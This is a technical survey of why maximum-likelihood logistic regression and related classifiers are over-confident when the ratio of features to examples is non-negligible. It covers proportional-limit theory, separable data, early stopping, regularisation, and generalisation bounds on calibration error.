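Classical theory keeps the number of features d fixed while the number of examples n grows. The fitted weights then approach the true ones, with errors of order 1/√n that are about as likely to be positive as negative. An alternative theory lets n and d grow together, so that d/n approaches a constant κ. Since a real data set has a fixed n and d, both limits are approximations, and the better choice is the more accurate one. With 4,000 examples and 800 features, the second limit approximates the data set by an infinitely large one with κ = 0.2. This second theory also keeps the variance of the true log-odds fixed at γ² as features are added, because otherwise almost all the true probabilities would move towards 0 or 1.

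In this limit the fitted weights do not converge to the true ones. Each weight has only a small error, but the number of weights keeps growing, so their combined error does not vanish. But averages over all the weights become predictable. The length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the true vector approach fixed values, which makes exact formulas possible. The results hold only while κ is below a threshold that depends on γ, because above that threshold the training data are separable.

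Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that the classical approximation can fail badly with five examples per feature, although textbooks often consider five or ten enough. They simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent Gaussian features and γ² = 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989. The fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times the true weights. For irrelevant features, which have true weights of zero, the fitted weights had a standard deviation of 4.75, while classical theory predicts 2.66. A standard significance test at the 5% level wrongly flagged 10.8% of irrelevant features.

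In their theory, each fitted weight behaves like α times the true weight plus normal noise. A system of three equations determines the inflation factor α and the size of the noise, and it depends on the true weights only through γ. For γ² = 5, the solution is α = 1.168 at κ = 0.1 and 1.499 at κ = 0.2. The limit is accurate at ordinary problem sizes. In simulations at κ = 0.1, the average inflation was 1.170 with 200 features and 1.168 with 800.

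### From fitted weights to calibration error

Bai and colleagues used this theory to calculate the calibration error. They assumed independent standard Gaussian features and a well-specified logistic model without an intercept, fitted by maximum likelihood without regularisation. Let w∗ be the true weight vector, ŵ the fitted one, θ the angle between them, and ‖w‖ the length of a vector w. With these features, ‖w∗‖ equals γ.

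Consider all the inputs that receive the prediction p. They share the same fitted logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which fixes the part of the input that lies along ŵ. The prediction carries no information about the other directions, where the input is still Gaussian. The true log-odds depend on both parts, because w∗ points partly along ŵ and partly away from it. Among these inputs, the true log-odds are therefore

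(‖w∗‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖) · z + ‖w∗‖ sin θ · Z

where Z is a standard normal variable. The frequency of the event is the average of the resulting probabilities:

E[Y | f(X) = p] = E_Z sigmoid( (‖w∗‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖) · z + ‖w∗‖ sin θ · Z )

This formula is exact for any weight vector ŵ, however we obtained it. The frequency can differ from p for two reasons.

First, the fitted logits are stretched. The multiplier in front of z, which plays much the same role as the calibration slope, is below 1 whenever ‖ŵ‖ exceeds ‖w∗‖ cos θ. Maximum likelihood makes ŵ too long, which lowers the multiplier. But even if ŵ had the same length as w∗, the logits would be stretched unless the two vectors also pointed in the same direction, because cos θ would be below 1.

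The other is the averaging over Z, which pulls the frequency towards 0.5. The sigmoid flattens as the log-odds rise above zero, so an input whose true log-odds are above the average gains less probability than an input equally far below it loses.

With the limiting values of Sur and Candès for κ = 0.2, the true vector has length 2.24, the fitted one has length 3.97, and the angle between them is about 32 degrees. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. The formula multiplies this by 0.48, so the average true log-odds are 1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74. The true log-odds vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.20, and averaging over them lowers the actual frequency of events predicted at 90% to 69%.

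### Over-confidence at every probability above one half

The three equations have no closed-form solution, so Bai and colleagues expanded the solution for small κ. They proved that, for every p above 0.5, the gap between p and the frequency approaches a positive limit when κ is small enough, and that this limit is

C_p κ + terms that are negligible compared with κ

The classifier is therefore over-confident at every predicted probability above 0.5, and by symmetry at every one below it. The size of the effect is about C_p · d/n. For logistic regression, their expansion simplifies to

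C_p = p(1 − p) [ a ln(p/(1 − p)) + b (p − 0.5) ]

The term with a comes from stretching and the term with b from averaging. Both constants depend only on ‖w∗‖. The constant b is 1 divided by the average of f∗(X)(1 − f∗(X)) over the inputs. In directions perpendicular to w∗, each fitted weight has a variance of about b/n. This noise makes ŵ longer, as in the shrinkage formula, and contributes b/‖w∗‖² to a. The inflation of the weights along the true direction contributes the rest.

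When ‖w∗‖ is 1, numerical integration gives b = 4.84 and a = 5.89, of which inflation along the true direction accounts for 1.05. The leading-order values are then:

| Prediction | C_p | Frequency at d/n = 0.01 | Frequency at d/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.593 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 1.54 | 0.785 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 1.34 | 0.887 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.987 | 0.96 |

The last column is approximate, because the neglected terms start to matter at d/n = 0.1. The absolute gap is largest for predictions near 0.8. At 0.9, stretching accounts for 87% of the gap and averaging for the rest. At 0.99 the gap is small in absolute terms, but when d/n = 0.1, the actual chance that the event will not happen is about 4%, compared with the 1% the model predicts.

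Bai and colleagues proved that CE is also proportional to d/n when d/n is small. If the true coefficient vector has length 1, CE is then about 0.96 · d/n.

### Simulations and an image experiment

The theorem covers infinitely large data sets with a sufficiently small κ, but its conclusions hold well outside that setting. Bai and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 100 features, a true weight vector w∗ of length 1, and d/n equal to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25. They fitted the model to five data sets at each ratio. Since they knew w∗, they could compute the calibration error from the exact formula without a test set. The fitted models were over-confident at every ratio, and more so at the higher ones. The average curves almost coincided with the limiting curves from the three equations, even with only 400 training examples.

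They also tested multiclass logistic regression on real images from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features per image. The fitted model was over-confident on the 5,000 test images. This alone would not support the theory, because a linear model of raw pixels is certainly misspecified. They therefore drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities and fitted a second model to those labels. This second model was well-specified and still had more training images than features, but it was even more over-confident.

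Misspecification therefore cannot be the cause in the second case. The experiment does not show why the over-confidence was worse with the artificial labels. One possible reason is that the first model's inflated weights became the true weights of the second problem, which gave it a stronger signal. Sur and Candès found that stronger signals lead to more inflation.

### The role of the sigmoid's curvature

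To find out which property of logistic regression causes the over-confidence, Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a general activation, the function that turns a logit into a probability. They considered smooth, increasing activations that are symmetric around a probability of 0.5, and generated the labels with the same activation that the model used. In this general case, the leading constant is

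C_p = g′(z) · z · a − g″(z) · b/2

where g is the activation and z is the logit at which g(z) = p. The constants a and b now depend on g as well, but both are always positive. The stretching term is therefore positive for every p above 0.5. The averaging term depends on the curvature g″. Where the activation is concave, so that its slope is falling, averaging lowers the frequency and adds to the over-confidence. Where it is convex, averaging raises the frequency and works against the stretching.

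An activation that is concave at all positive logits, like the sigmoid, therefore gives over-confidence at every level. Under-confidence requires enough convexity to outweigh the stretching. Bai and colleagues found an example close to

g(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π

with g equal to 0 below this range and 1 above it. This function is almost flat around z = 0 and is convex up to z = π. In their simulations it produced under-confidence, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. No activation of this kind can be under-confident at every level above 0.5, because a function that rises towards 1 must eventually flatten out.

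To keep the training problem convex, Bai and colleagues paired each activation with a matching loss whose slope in the logit is g(z) − Y. This is log loss for the sigmoid but a different loss for the activation in their example, so the example does not show that maximum likelihood can be under-confident.

### Why the bound from log loss gives a slower rate

At d/n = 0.01, the bound on CE from excess log loss, √(d/(4n)), is 0.05, while the formula above gives an actual CE of about 0.0096 when the true length is 1. The bound is larger because it counts all the excess loss as miscalibration.

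The fitted vector is at a small angle, of order √(d/n), to the true one. Its predictions are therefore too high for some inputs and too low for others by an amount of the same order. These errors largely cancel among inputs that receive the same prediction, as in the circle example of Liu and colleagues before they divided the inputs into groups. The remainder is proportional to the square of the angle, so it is of order d/n.

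Splitting the excess loss into calibration and refinement confirms this. For a true length of 1, the calibration part is about 3.5 · (d/n)² to leading order, while the total is about 0.5 · d/n. At d/n = 0.01, miscalibration accounts for 0.00035 of an excess of 0.005, or 7%, and refinement loss accounts for the rest.

The d/n rate is consistent with classical theory, in which errors are of order 1/√n. When d is fixed, the gap at a given prediction is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of order 1/√n. Bai and colleagues point out that the model is then about as likely to be under-confident as over-confident at that level. There is still a systematic bias of order d/n, but it is much smaller than the random error when n is large and d is fixed. The bias exceeds the random error once d is larger than some multiple of √n. This always happens eventually if d grows in proportion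 to n, which is why the theorem can give the sign of the error with certainty.

Leading-order estimates of CE for n = 10,000 and a true length of 1 show the change:

| Features | CE from random error | CE from systematic bias | Bound √(d/(4n)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Here the two contributions are equal at about 30 features, or 0.3√n. The chance that the fitted model is over-confident at a prediction of 0.9 is about 60% with 10 features and above 99% with 100.

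A finite-sample theorem supports this picture, though it doesn't complete it. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, studied how far the length of the fitted vector can be from the true length R, for R of at least 1. Provided that n is at least a constant times Rd, they proved that with high probability the error is at most of order

√(R³/n) + R²d/n

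up to logarithmic factors. The √(R³/n) term is random error that no method can avoid, even one that knows the true direction. The R²d/n term matches the systematic bias. To leading order in the proportional limit, they calculate that ŵ is too long by d/(2Rqn), where q is the average of Z² · p(1 − p) for a standard normal Z and a true probability p = sigmoid(RZ). When R = 1 this is 3.47 · d/n, the same value that Bai and colleagues' expansion gives.

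In Chen and Mazumdar's simulations, the formula also predicted the average excess length when d and n did not grow in proportion. The theorem gives only an upper bound, but they conjecture that maximum likelihood does have a bias of this order in finite samples, which is still unproven. They also construct another estimator of the length that avoids the R²d/n term, so the training data contain enough information to correct the length.

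### How much true probabilities vary at one prediction

In this model, the true probabilities of inputs that share a prediction can be far from their average. With the limiting values of Sur and Candès for κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, events given a prediction of 0.9 happen 81% of the time, but 95% of those inputs have true probabilities between 0.49 and 0.96. Replacing 0.9 with 0.81 would calibrate these predictions but would not narrow that range.

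Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, asked how much of this variation a better method could remove. They derived the joint distribution of three probabilities for the same input: the true one, the one from logistic regression, and the one from the Bayes-optimal classifier. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which is perfectly calibrated in the limit, averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data. Using it requires knowing the distributions that generate the true weights and the labels, so it is a benchmark rather than a practical method.

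For inputs with the same logistic prediction, the Bayes-optimal probabilities have the same average as the true probabilities but vary much less. Even the best possible method therefore cannot recover most of the variation in the true probabilities from the same training data. With ten examples per feature and moderate label noise, unregularised logistic regression had a test error of 17.4%, compared with 17.3% for the Bayes-optimal classifier and 14.8% for a classifier using the true probabilities. In this setting, logistic regression's over-confidence was a much larger problem than its choice of labels.

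Clarté and colleagues mostly generated labels from a probit model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. This makes logistic regression slightly misspecified, so its calibration error levels off above zero as the data increase. At their moderate noise level, the limiting formula implies that with unlimited data, events predicted at 0.75 happen about 73% of the time and events predicted at 0.99 happen about 99.5% of the time. In this limit, the model is over-confident for predictions below about 0.94 and under-confident for predictions above it. At a prediction of 0.99, limited data make the model over-confident until there are about 50 examples per feature, after which it becomes under-confident.

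When they generated the labels with the sigmoid instead, the error kept shrinking. Between 10 and 10,000 examples per feature, the fitted exponents of d/n at predictions of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 were 0.99, 1.00 and 1.04, which agrees with the rate Bai and colleagues proved. A steady decline towards zero thus depends on the model being well specified. Clarté and colleagues note that real data rarely meet this condition exactly.

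### Other inputs, intercepts and more classes

The exact formula relies on Gaussian inputs, because only then is the prediction independent of the other directions. With many features, this condition can often be relaxed, because a weighted sum of many independent features is approximately normal whatever their individual distributions, as long as extreme values are rare and the sum isn't dominated by a few features. Sur and Candès repeated their simulation with features that imitate genetic markers, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2 before rescaling. The predicted inflation of 1.499 was again correct.

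Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, used the formula for the event frequency to correct a model's predictions. They estimate the angle θ from the data and replace each prediction with the frequency that the formula gives. They proved that the corrected model is calibrated in the proportional limit, for Gaussian features with a known covariance. Among all functions of the fitted logit, it also comes closest to the true probabilities. The theory covers penalised fits as well as plain maximum likelihood. In simulations, the correction also worked for binary and uniformly distributed features, but Li and Sur give only an informal argument for extending the proof to these features.

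Li and Sur then used real features with simulated labels, so that they knew the true weights. On image features from a pretrained network, with 300 training examples and 512 features, the correction reduced the binned ECE from 0.124 to 0.020. On text features, the ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.025. These results support the formula for inputs that are far from Gaussian. They do not test the complete method, because Li and Sur used the true angle instead of the estimate, which was unstable on real features.

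Other work relaxes different assumptions. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) covers models that estimate an intercept, which Bai and colleagues leave out, but uses a penalised form of maximum likelihood. Chardon and colleagues extend their finite-sample guarantees to some non-Gaussian inputs and to misspecified models, but these guarantees concern excess log loss, which does not determine whether the model is over-confident.

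The theory is still incomplete for more than two classes. A single angle no longer describes the error, because each fitted weight vector can be partly aligned with the true vectors of the other classes. Li and Sur outline a correction that uses the angles between all the fitted and true vectors, but they know of no method for estimating these angles from data.

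## Separable data, early stopping and regularisation

The exact formulas for logistic regression hold only when the training data are not separable. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the training loss, so the likelihood has no finite maximiser. The calibration error then depends on how the model is trained and when training stops.

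### When the data are separable

A counting theorem by Thomas Cover from the 1960s gives the probability that data are separable when the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the features. For n examples with d features, it equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. For n = 1,000, this is about 0.1% with 450 features, 50% with 500 and 99.9% with 550. As n grows with d/n fixed, the probability approaches 1 if d/n is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below.

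Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended this result to Gaussian features that do carry information about the labels. For balanced classes, the threshold on d/n is

min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

Here Z is a standard normal variable. V is another standard normal variable, X, multiplied by a label of +1 or −1, and the log-odds of the label +1 are γX. As before, γ² is the variance of the true log-odds. When γ = 0, the minimum is at t = 0 and the threshold is half the average of Z², or 1/2. As γ grows, V becomes mostly positive, and a negative t makes the expression smaller. At γ² = 5, the value in the earlier simulations, the threshold is about 0.33, so the data are separable with fewer than about three examples per feature.

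Unbalanced classes also lower the threshold, to 0.255 if the features carry no signal but 90% of the labels are positive. In simulations with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur found a finite maximiser in every data set when d/n was below 0.24 and in none when it was above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) establishes similar thresholds for other binary models and for inputs with elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

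### Where gradient descent goes

Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest, does not stop by itself on separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights of a logistic regression are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

For almost all data sets, the remainder stays bounded. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 in size with the correct sign. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

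The log loss has no explicit term for this margin, so the bias towards it is called implicit. It arises because the loss on an example with a large correct logit m is about e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest logits contribute almost the whole gradient. The weights increasingly become a combination of those examples.

The direction of the weight vector converges very slowly. Between a thousand and a million steps, the training loss falls by a factor of about 1,000, but the distance from the limiting direction only halves, because it shrinks as 1/ln t after t steps. Over the same period, the logits of the training examples nearest the decision boundary grow by about 6.9. Soudry and colleagues conclude that further training can improve classification even when the training loss is tiny and the validation loss is rising. The limiting direction depends on the algorithm, and they note that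 adaptive methods such as Adam have a different implicit bias.

When d exceeds n, infinitely many directions separate the training data, and some classify new data much better than others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin result to explain why gradient descent can find one that does well. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the theory to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), they also observed growing margins in networks trained on the MNIST and CIFAR image benchmarks.

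The growing length of the weight vector affects calibration more than its direction does. As the length grows, predictions approach 0 or 1 for every input not exactly on the limiting boundary. A model that predicts only 0 or 1 has CE equal to its test error, so CE tends to the test error. If the true log-odds are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, even f∗ gets about 32% of labels wrong, so CE at convergence is at least about 0.32.

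The limit is different at a fixed prediction p, where Clarté and colleagues found that the gap tends to p − 0.5 when the data are separable. As the weights grow, the model gives a prediction such as 0.75 only to inputs ever closer to the boundary, where the event happens about half the time. The gap at 0.75 therefore tends to 0.25, but hardly any inputs receive that prediction.

### Early stopping in logistic regression

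Wu and colleagues analyse gradient descent that starts from zero weights and takes small steps of fixed size. They assume Gaussian features and a well-specified logistic model. The number of features can exceed n or even be infinite, if the feature variances have a finite sum T and the true log-odds have finite variance.

Let D be the mean squared distance between f(X) and f∗(X), which Wu and colleagues call the calibration error. They use the chain

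excess error ≤ 2√D ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

where the excess error is the model's error rate minus that of f∗. If f and f∗ choose different labels for an input, the extra chance of a mistake is 2|f∗ − 1/2|. The two probabilities then lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so this is at most 2|f∗ − f|. Averaging gives the left inequality, and Pinsker's inequality gives the right one. An excess log loss of 0.005, for example, limits the excess error to 0.10.

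The remaining task is to bound the excess log loss. For any k, let w_k keep the k components of the true weight vector w∗ that contribute most to the variance of the log-odds, and let v_k be the variance that the other components contribute. With a suitable stopping time, the excess log loss is at most of order

‖w_k‖ √(T/n) + v_k

up to logarithmic factors, provided that ‖w_k‖²T is at least 1. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms shrink to zero. Early-stopped gradient descent therefore approaches f∗ in every problem that satisfies the assumptions.

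When w∗ has finite length, a later stopping time gives a faster rate. Let λ_i be the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction, in decreasing order. Under mild conditions on the scale of the problem, the bound for any k becomes, again up to logarithmic factors,

‖w∗‖ ( k/n + √((λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/n) + √T/n )

For d independent features of unit variance and ‖w∗‖ of about 1, the two bounds reduce to √(d/n) and the classical rate d/n. Neither is informative when d exceeds n. The theory still covers over-parametrised models because the bounds depend on the variances of the features rather than the number of features. If the variances λ_i are 1/i², the excess log loss falls as n^(−2/3) however many features there are. The resulting bound on CE falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

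The proof rests on an inequality that compares the weights after t steps of size η with any other weight vector u:

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + training loss of w(t) ≤ training loss of u + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

Suppose training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than that of u. One step earlier the loss was still higher, so by the inequality the weights were within ‖u‖ of u and had length at most 2‖u‖. The last step adds little to this length. A Rademacher complexity argument shows that training loss and population loss differ by at most order ‖u‖√(T/n) for all weight vectors of about this length. The stopped model's population loss can therefore exceed that of u by at most about twice this amount. Taking u = w_k gives the general bound.

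Without early stopping, the population log loss grows without limit and D stays above a positive constant. To prove this, Wu and colleagues consider the fixed share of the population whose inputs have moderate true log-odds and are not too close to the limiting boundary. At these inputs, the fitted logits grow in proportion to ‖w(t)‖, but both labels keep a positive probability, so the expected loss from the wrong label also grows. The predictions tend to 0 or 1 while f∗ stays away from both, which bounds D below. CE also stays above a positive constant, because it tends to the test error.

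A simulation with d = 2,000 and n = 1,000 illustrates both results. The variance of the i-th feature is 1/i², and the true weights are 1 for the first 100 features and 0 for the rest. At a well-chosen stopping time, the population log loss and error rate are both close to those of f∗, but both get worse once the model starts to fit every training label. Wu and colleagues did not plot calibration, but f∗ has an error rate of about 29%, so the CE must tend to at least 0.29 if training continues.

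Wu and colleagues prove that late training also harms classification in a class of problems where the true weights are sparse and the number of features is of order n ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Every linear rule that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error.

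These theorems do not give a practical stopping rule, because the stopping time depends on the training loss of w_k or w∗, which is unknown outside a simulation. Wu and colleagues present the results as guarantees for an optimally tuned stopping time. A developer would instead choose the stopping time using held-out data, a method the theorems do not analyse. If the model is misspecified, the general bound still limits the log loss relative to the best linear model, but it no longer limits the calibration error.

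### Early-stopped shallow networks

A wide neural network can approximate any f∗, so a linear model no longer needs to be well specified. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent trains only the weights into the hidden layer. The inputs must be bounded, but their distribution and f∗ are otherwise arbitrary.

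Ji and colleagues proved that the population log loss of a suitably early-stopped network approaches that of f∗ as the sample size, width and training time grow together. The predicted probabilities then also approach f∗, by the same inequality that Wu and colleagues use. The required width and sample size are smaller if a simple model with random features approximates f∗ well.

The sizes in the general guarantee are far from practical. For example, the theorem allows √n/8 steps and n^(20/3) hidden units, which for 1,000 examples means about four steps and 10²⁰ units. The proof also keeps the weights close to their random starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, so it does not cover networks that learn new features.

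Ji and colleagues show that fitting every label is harmful when there is only one input variable, although they do not prove that early stopping is necessary. Their argument applies to rules that fit all the training labels and do not change their decision between neighbouring examples with the same label. Where f∗ is 0.8, about 4% of neighbouring pairs have two negative labels, and such a rule makes the wrong decision throughout the interval between them. More data make these intervals shorter but also more numerous, so the excess error does not vanish. In higher dimensions, some rules that fit every label perform well, so the argument does not extend to all networks.

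### Early stopping compared with an L2 penalty

An L2 (ridge) penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, also keeps the weights finite on separable data. Wu and colleagues show that it resembles early stopping. If λ = 1/(ηt), the early-stopped weights w(t) and the penalised weights differ by at most ‖w(t)‖/√2. The early-stopped vector is therefore between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

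This holds for every smooth convex loss and every stopping time, but the comparison is loose. Two models within these limits can have very different calibration errors, because tripling all the logits turns a prediction of 0.73 into 0.95. On separable data, Wu and colleagues found a closer link late in training. If the training examples nearest the boundary span all the others, then for a suitable choice of λ at each step, the distance between the two weight vectors tends to zero even as their lengths tend to infinity. Without that condition, the distance can grow without limit, as they show with a data set of two examples.

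Their bounds for early stopping also apply, with small changes, to the L2 penalty. Fujisawa and Futami bound the smooth calibration error of L2-regularised models directly.

Developers usually choose the penalty on validation data, and the best value depends on what they measure. For logistic regression on labels from a probit model, Clarté and colleagues compared the penalty that minimises classification error with the one that minimises log loss. The two penalties gave almost the same test error and test loss. But in most settings, the penalty chosen by log loss made the model much less over-confident at a prediction of 0.75. With few examples per feature, it made the model slightly under-confident. With more data and more label noise, the penalty chosen by classification error gave better calibration.

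### More parameters at a fixed sample size

In the model of Bai and colleagues, d is both the number of input variables and the number of parameters, so their d/n result does not show that adding parameters alone always makes a model more over-confident. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separate the two numbers by passing the inputs through a fixed random layer with p outputs and fitting a ridge logistic regression to those outputs. They kept two examples per input variable and varied p.

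With almost no penalty, the test error shows double descent. It rises to a peak near the value of p at which the training data become separable, then falls as p increases further. Over-confidence also peaks there, and events predicted with probability 0.75 happen only half the time. Clarté and colleagues consider this gap of 0.25 the worst possible. Beyond the peak, more parameters can improve calibration, but only with some penalty, however small. Without one, the weights would diverge and the gap would stay at 0.25.

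Choosing the penalty that minimises classification error removes the peak in test error but not the peak in over-confidence. Choosing the penalty that minimises log loss gives better calibration, and the classifier shifts from over-confident to under-confident as p grows. Temperature scaling removes the calibration peak under either choice and reduces the gap at 0.75 to about 0.1 percentage points. In this model, choosing the penalty by classification error and then applying temperature scaling worked best, giving the lowest test error and very good calibration.

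### Better decisions with worse probabilities

A linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, but its probabilities also depend on the vector's length. Longer training or a weaker penalty can therefore improve the decisions while making the probabilities much less well calibrated.

Suppose the true probability is 0.8 for half the inputs and 0.2 for the other half. Early in training, a model picks the likelier label for 90% of inputs, with a confidence of 0.74 throughout. It is right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so its confidence is calibrated. Later it picks the likelier label for 95% of inputs, but with a confidence of 0.99:

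| Model | Error rate | Confidence | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 26% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.573 |
| Late | 23% | 0.99 | 0.22 | 1.067 |
| Late, rescaled | 23% | 0.77 | 0 | 0.539 |

The late model distinguishes the inputs better, and it has the lowest log loss of the three once its logits are rescaled. Its log loss is much higher before rescaling.

This is why Berta and colleagues object to stopping when the validation loss is lowest. In a ResNet, they observed that the calibration and refinement parts of the loss are smallest at different training times. For a simplified model of regularised logistic regression with many features, they prove that the two parts are smallest at different penalty strengths. They propose stopping when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, and keeping the rescaled model. In their experiments with several architectures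 and kinds of data, this gave a lower test loss than ordinary early stopping.

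## Bounds on the gap between training and test calibration error

A trained model's excess log loss is usually unknown, but we can compute its calibration error on the training set, which suggests a strategy in two parts. The first is to find conditions under which training makes the calibration error small on the training examples. The second is to limit how much larger it can be on new data. For the smooth calibration error (smCE), the strategy uses the inequality

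population smCE ≤ training smCE + largest gap over the model class

where a model's gap is the absolute difference between its population smCE and its training smCE. The inequality holds whether or not the model is well-specified.

For a single model chosen before seeing the training data, the training set works like a test set and the gap is of order 1/√n. But a trained model depends on the training examples, so it may fit them better than new ones. The bound must therefore hold simultaneously for every model that training could have returned, a requirement called uniform convergence.

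### Uniform convergence of smCE

The usual proofs of uniform convergence concern losses such as log loss. For a fixed model, the training log loss is an average of n independent terms, one per example. The training smCE is also an average, but each term contains the function h that maximizes the average, and h depends on all the examples.

Suppose three training examples have predictions of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. If their labels are 1, 1 and 0, the best h is close to +1 at all three predictions, because its slope is limited and it can't change much between them. If the middle label is 0 instead, the best h is close to −1 at all three. Changing one label therefore changes the terms of the other two examples, so the terms are not independent.

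Futami and Nitanda use the bounded-differences inequality, which applies even though the inequalities for averages of independent terms do not. Replacing one example changes the average by at most 2/n for every h, so it also changes the maximum over h by at most 2/n.

The choice of h causes a second difficulty. Treating every combination of a model f and a function h as a separate function makes the bound much worse, because the bound then depends on the complexity of the combined class, which is typically much richer than the class of models alone.

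Covering numbers avoid this cost. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of models such that every model in the class is within ε of one of them at every input. Two models that differ by at most ε everywhere have smCEs that differ by at most 2ε, on the training set and in the population. It is therefore enough to control the N(ε) representatives. For each of them, the choice of h costs only a term of order 1/√n, as it does on a test set. A simple version of the argument gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

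largest gap ≤ 4ε + C/√n + √(2 ln(2N(ε)/δ) / n)

where C is a constant. Futami and Nitanda's version combines many values of ε, which gives a sharper result. They also restate it in terms of the Rademacher complexity R of the model class on 2n examples:

largest gap ≤ C₁ R (ln 2n)² + C₂/√n + √(2 ln(3/δ) / n)

The theorem does not specify the constants C₁ and C₂. The factor (ln 2n)², which comes from converting covering numbers into Rademacher complexity, is about 133 at n = 50,000, so even with C₁ = 1 the bound is vacuous unless R is below 0.0075.

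For a smooth model with d parameters, ln N(ε) is roughly d times ln(1/ε), so the covering bound is of order √(d/n). The bound from excess log loss, √(d/(4n)), is of the same order but requires a well-specified model. Both bounds are loose for the well-specified logistic regressions discussed earlier, whose CE falls in proportion to d/n.

### Boosted trees

A small gap is useful only if the training smCE is also small. Futami and Nitanda analyse the training smCE for three training methods, beginning with gradient boosting, which builds a logit by adding one decision tree at each step.

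The training loss falls fastest when the logits change in the direction of the residuals Y − f(X). Boosting chooses the tree whose outputs have the largest average product with these residuals. The dual smCE is also the largest average product with the residuals, but over functions of the logit with limited slope. If the trees can approximate those functions, a large dual smCE on the training set means another tree can still lower the loss.

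In the version they study, the logit is a weighted average of trees whose outputs lie between −M and M. They state that if each tree has depth at least d, the number of input variables, then the best of the first T models has a training dual smCE of at most order M²/T. Combined with the uniform bound, this gives a population smCE of at most ε after 1/ε steps with 1/ε² examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

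The depth condition makes this sample size misleading. A tree of depth d can have 2^d leaves, and the bound on the gap contains the term

√(2^d (ln 2n)⁵ / n)

With 20 input variables, 2^d is about a million, so even without the logarithms, n would have to exceed a million before this term fell below 1. With the logarithms, and with the unspecified constant set to 1, the term is 1.13 for a single input variable and a million examples. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that the depth condition is stronger than necessary in practice, since shallow trees often give well-calibrated predictions.

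The M²/T rate also requires M to be large enough not to restrict the predictions. For example, if every training label is 1 and M is 2, no prediction can exceed 0.88, so the training smCE remains at least 0.12 however many trees we add.

### Kernel boosting and two-layer networks

Kernel boosting replaces the trees with functions built from a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. Here Futami and Nitanda assume that the training data are separable with margin m, meaning that some function of norm 1 in the kernel's class is at least m on every positive training example and at most −m on every negative one.

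Under this assumption, the average of |Y − f(X)| over the training set shrinks as training continues. The training smCE is at most this average, since h lies between −1 and 1. But longer training also allows larger functions, which increases the complexity term. With step size w and T steps, the training term falls as 1/(m√(wT)), while the complexity term grows as √(wT/n). Balancing the two terms gives the sample size in the table.

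The same approach works for a network with one hidden layer, if the layer is wide enough for the network to behave like a kernel method. Futami and Nitanda give two settings for the network, which differ in its width and in how its output is scaled. To reach an smCE and an error rate of at most ε, the methods need the following orders of magnitude, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Method | Main condition | Training steps | Examples |
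|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (smCE only) | Depth at least d | ε^(−1) | ε^(−2) |
| Kernel boosting | Margin m | m^(−2) ε^(−2) | m^(−2) ε^(−4) |
| Two-layer network, first setting | Margin m | m^(−2) ε^(−2) | m^(−2) ε^(−4) |
| Two-layer network, second setting | Margin m | m^(−2) ε^(−1) | ε^(−2) |

For a margin m of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the sample size for kernel boosting is 16 million, ignoring constant factors. The second network setting needs far fewer examples, but the number of hidden units must grow in proportion to m^(−2) ε^(−3/2), up to a logarithmic factor.

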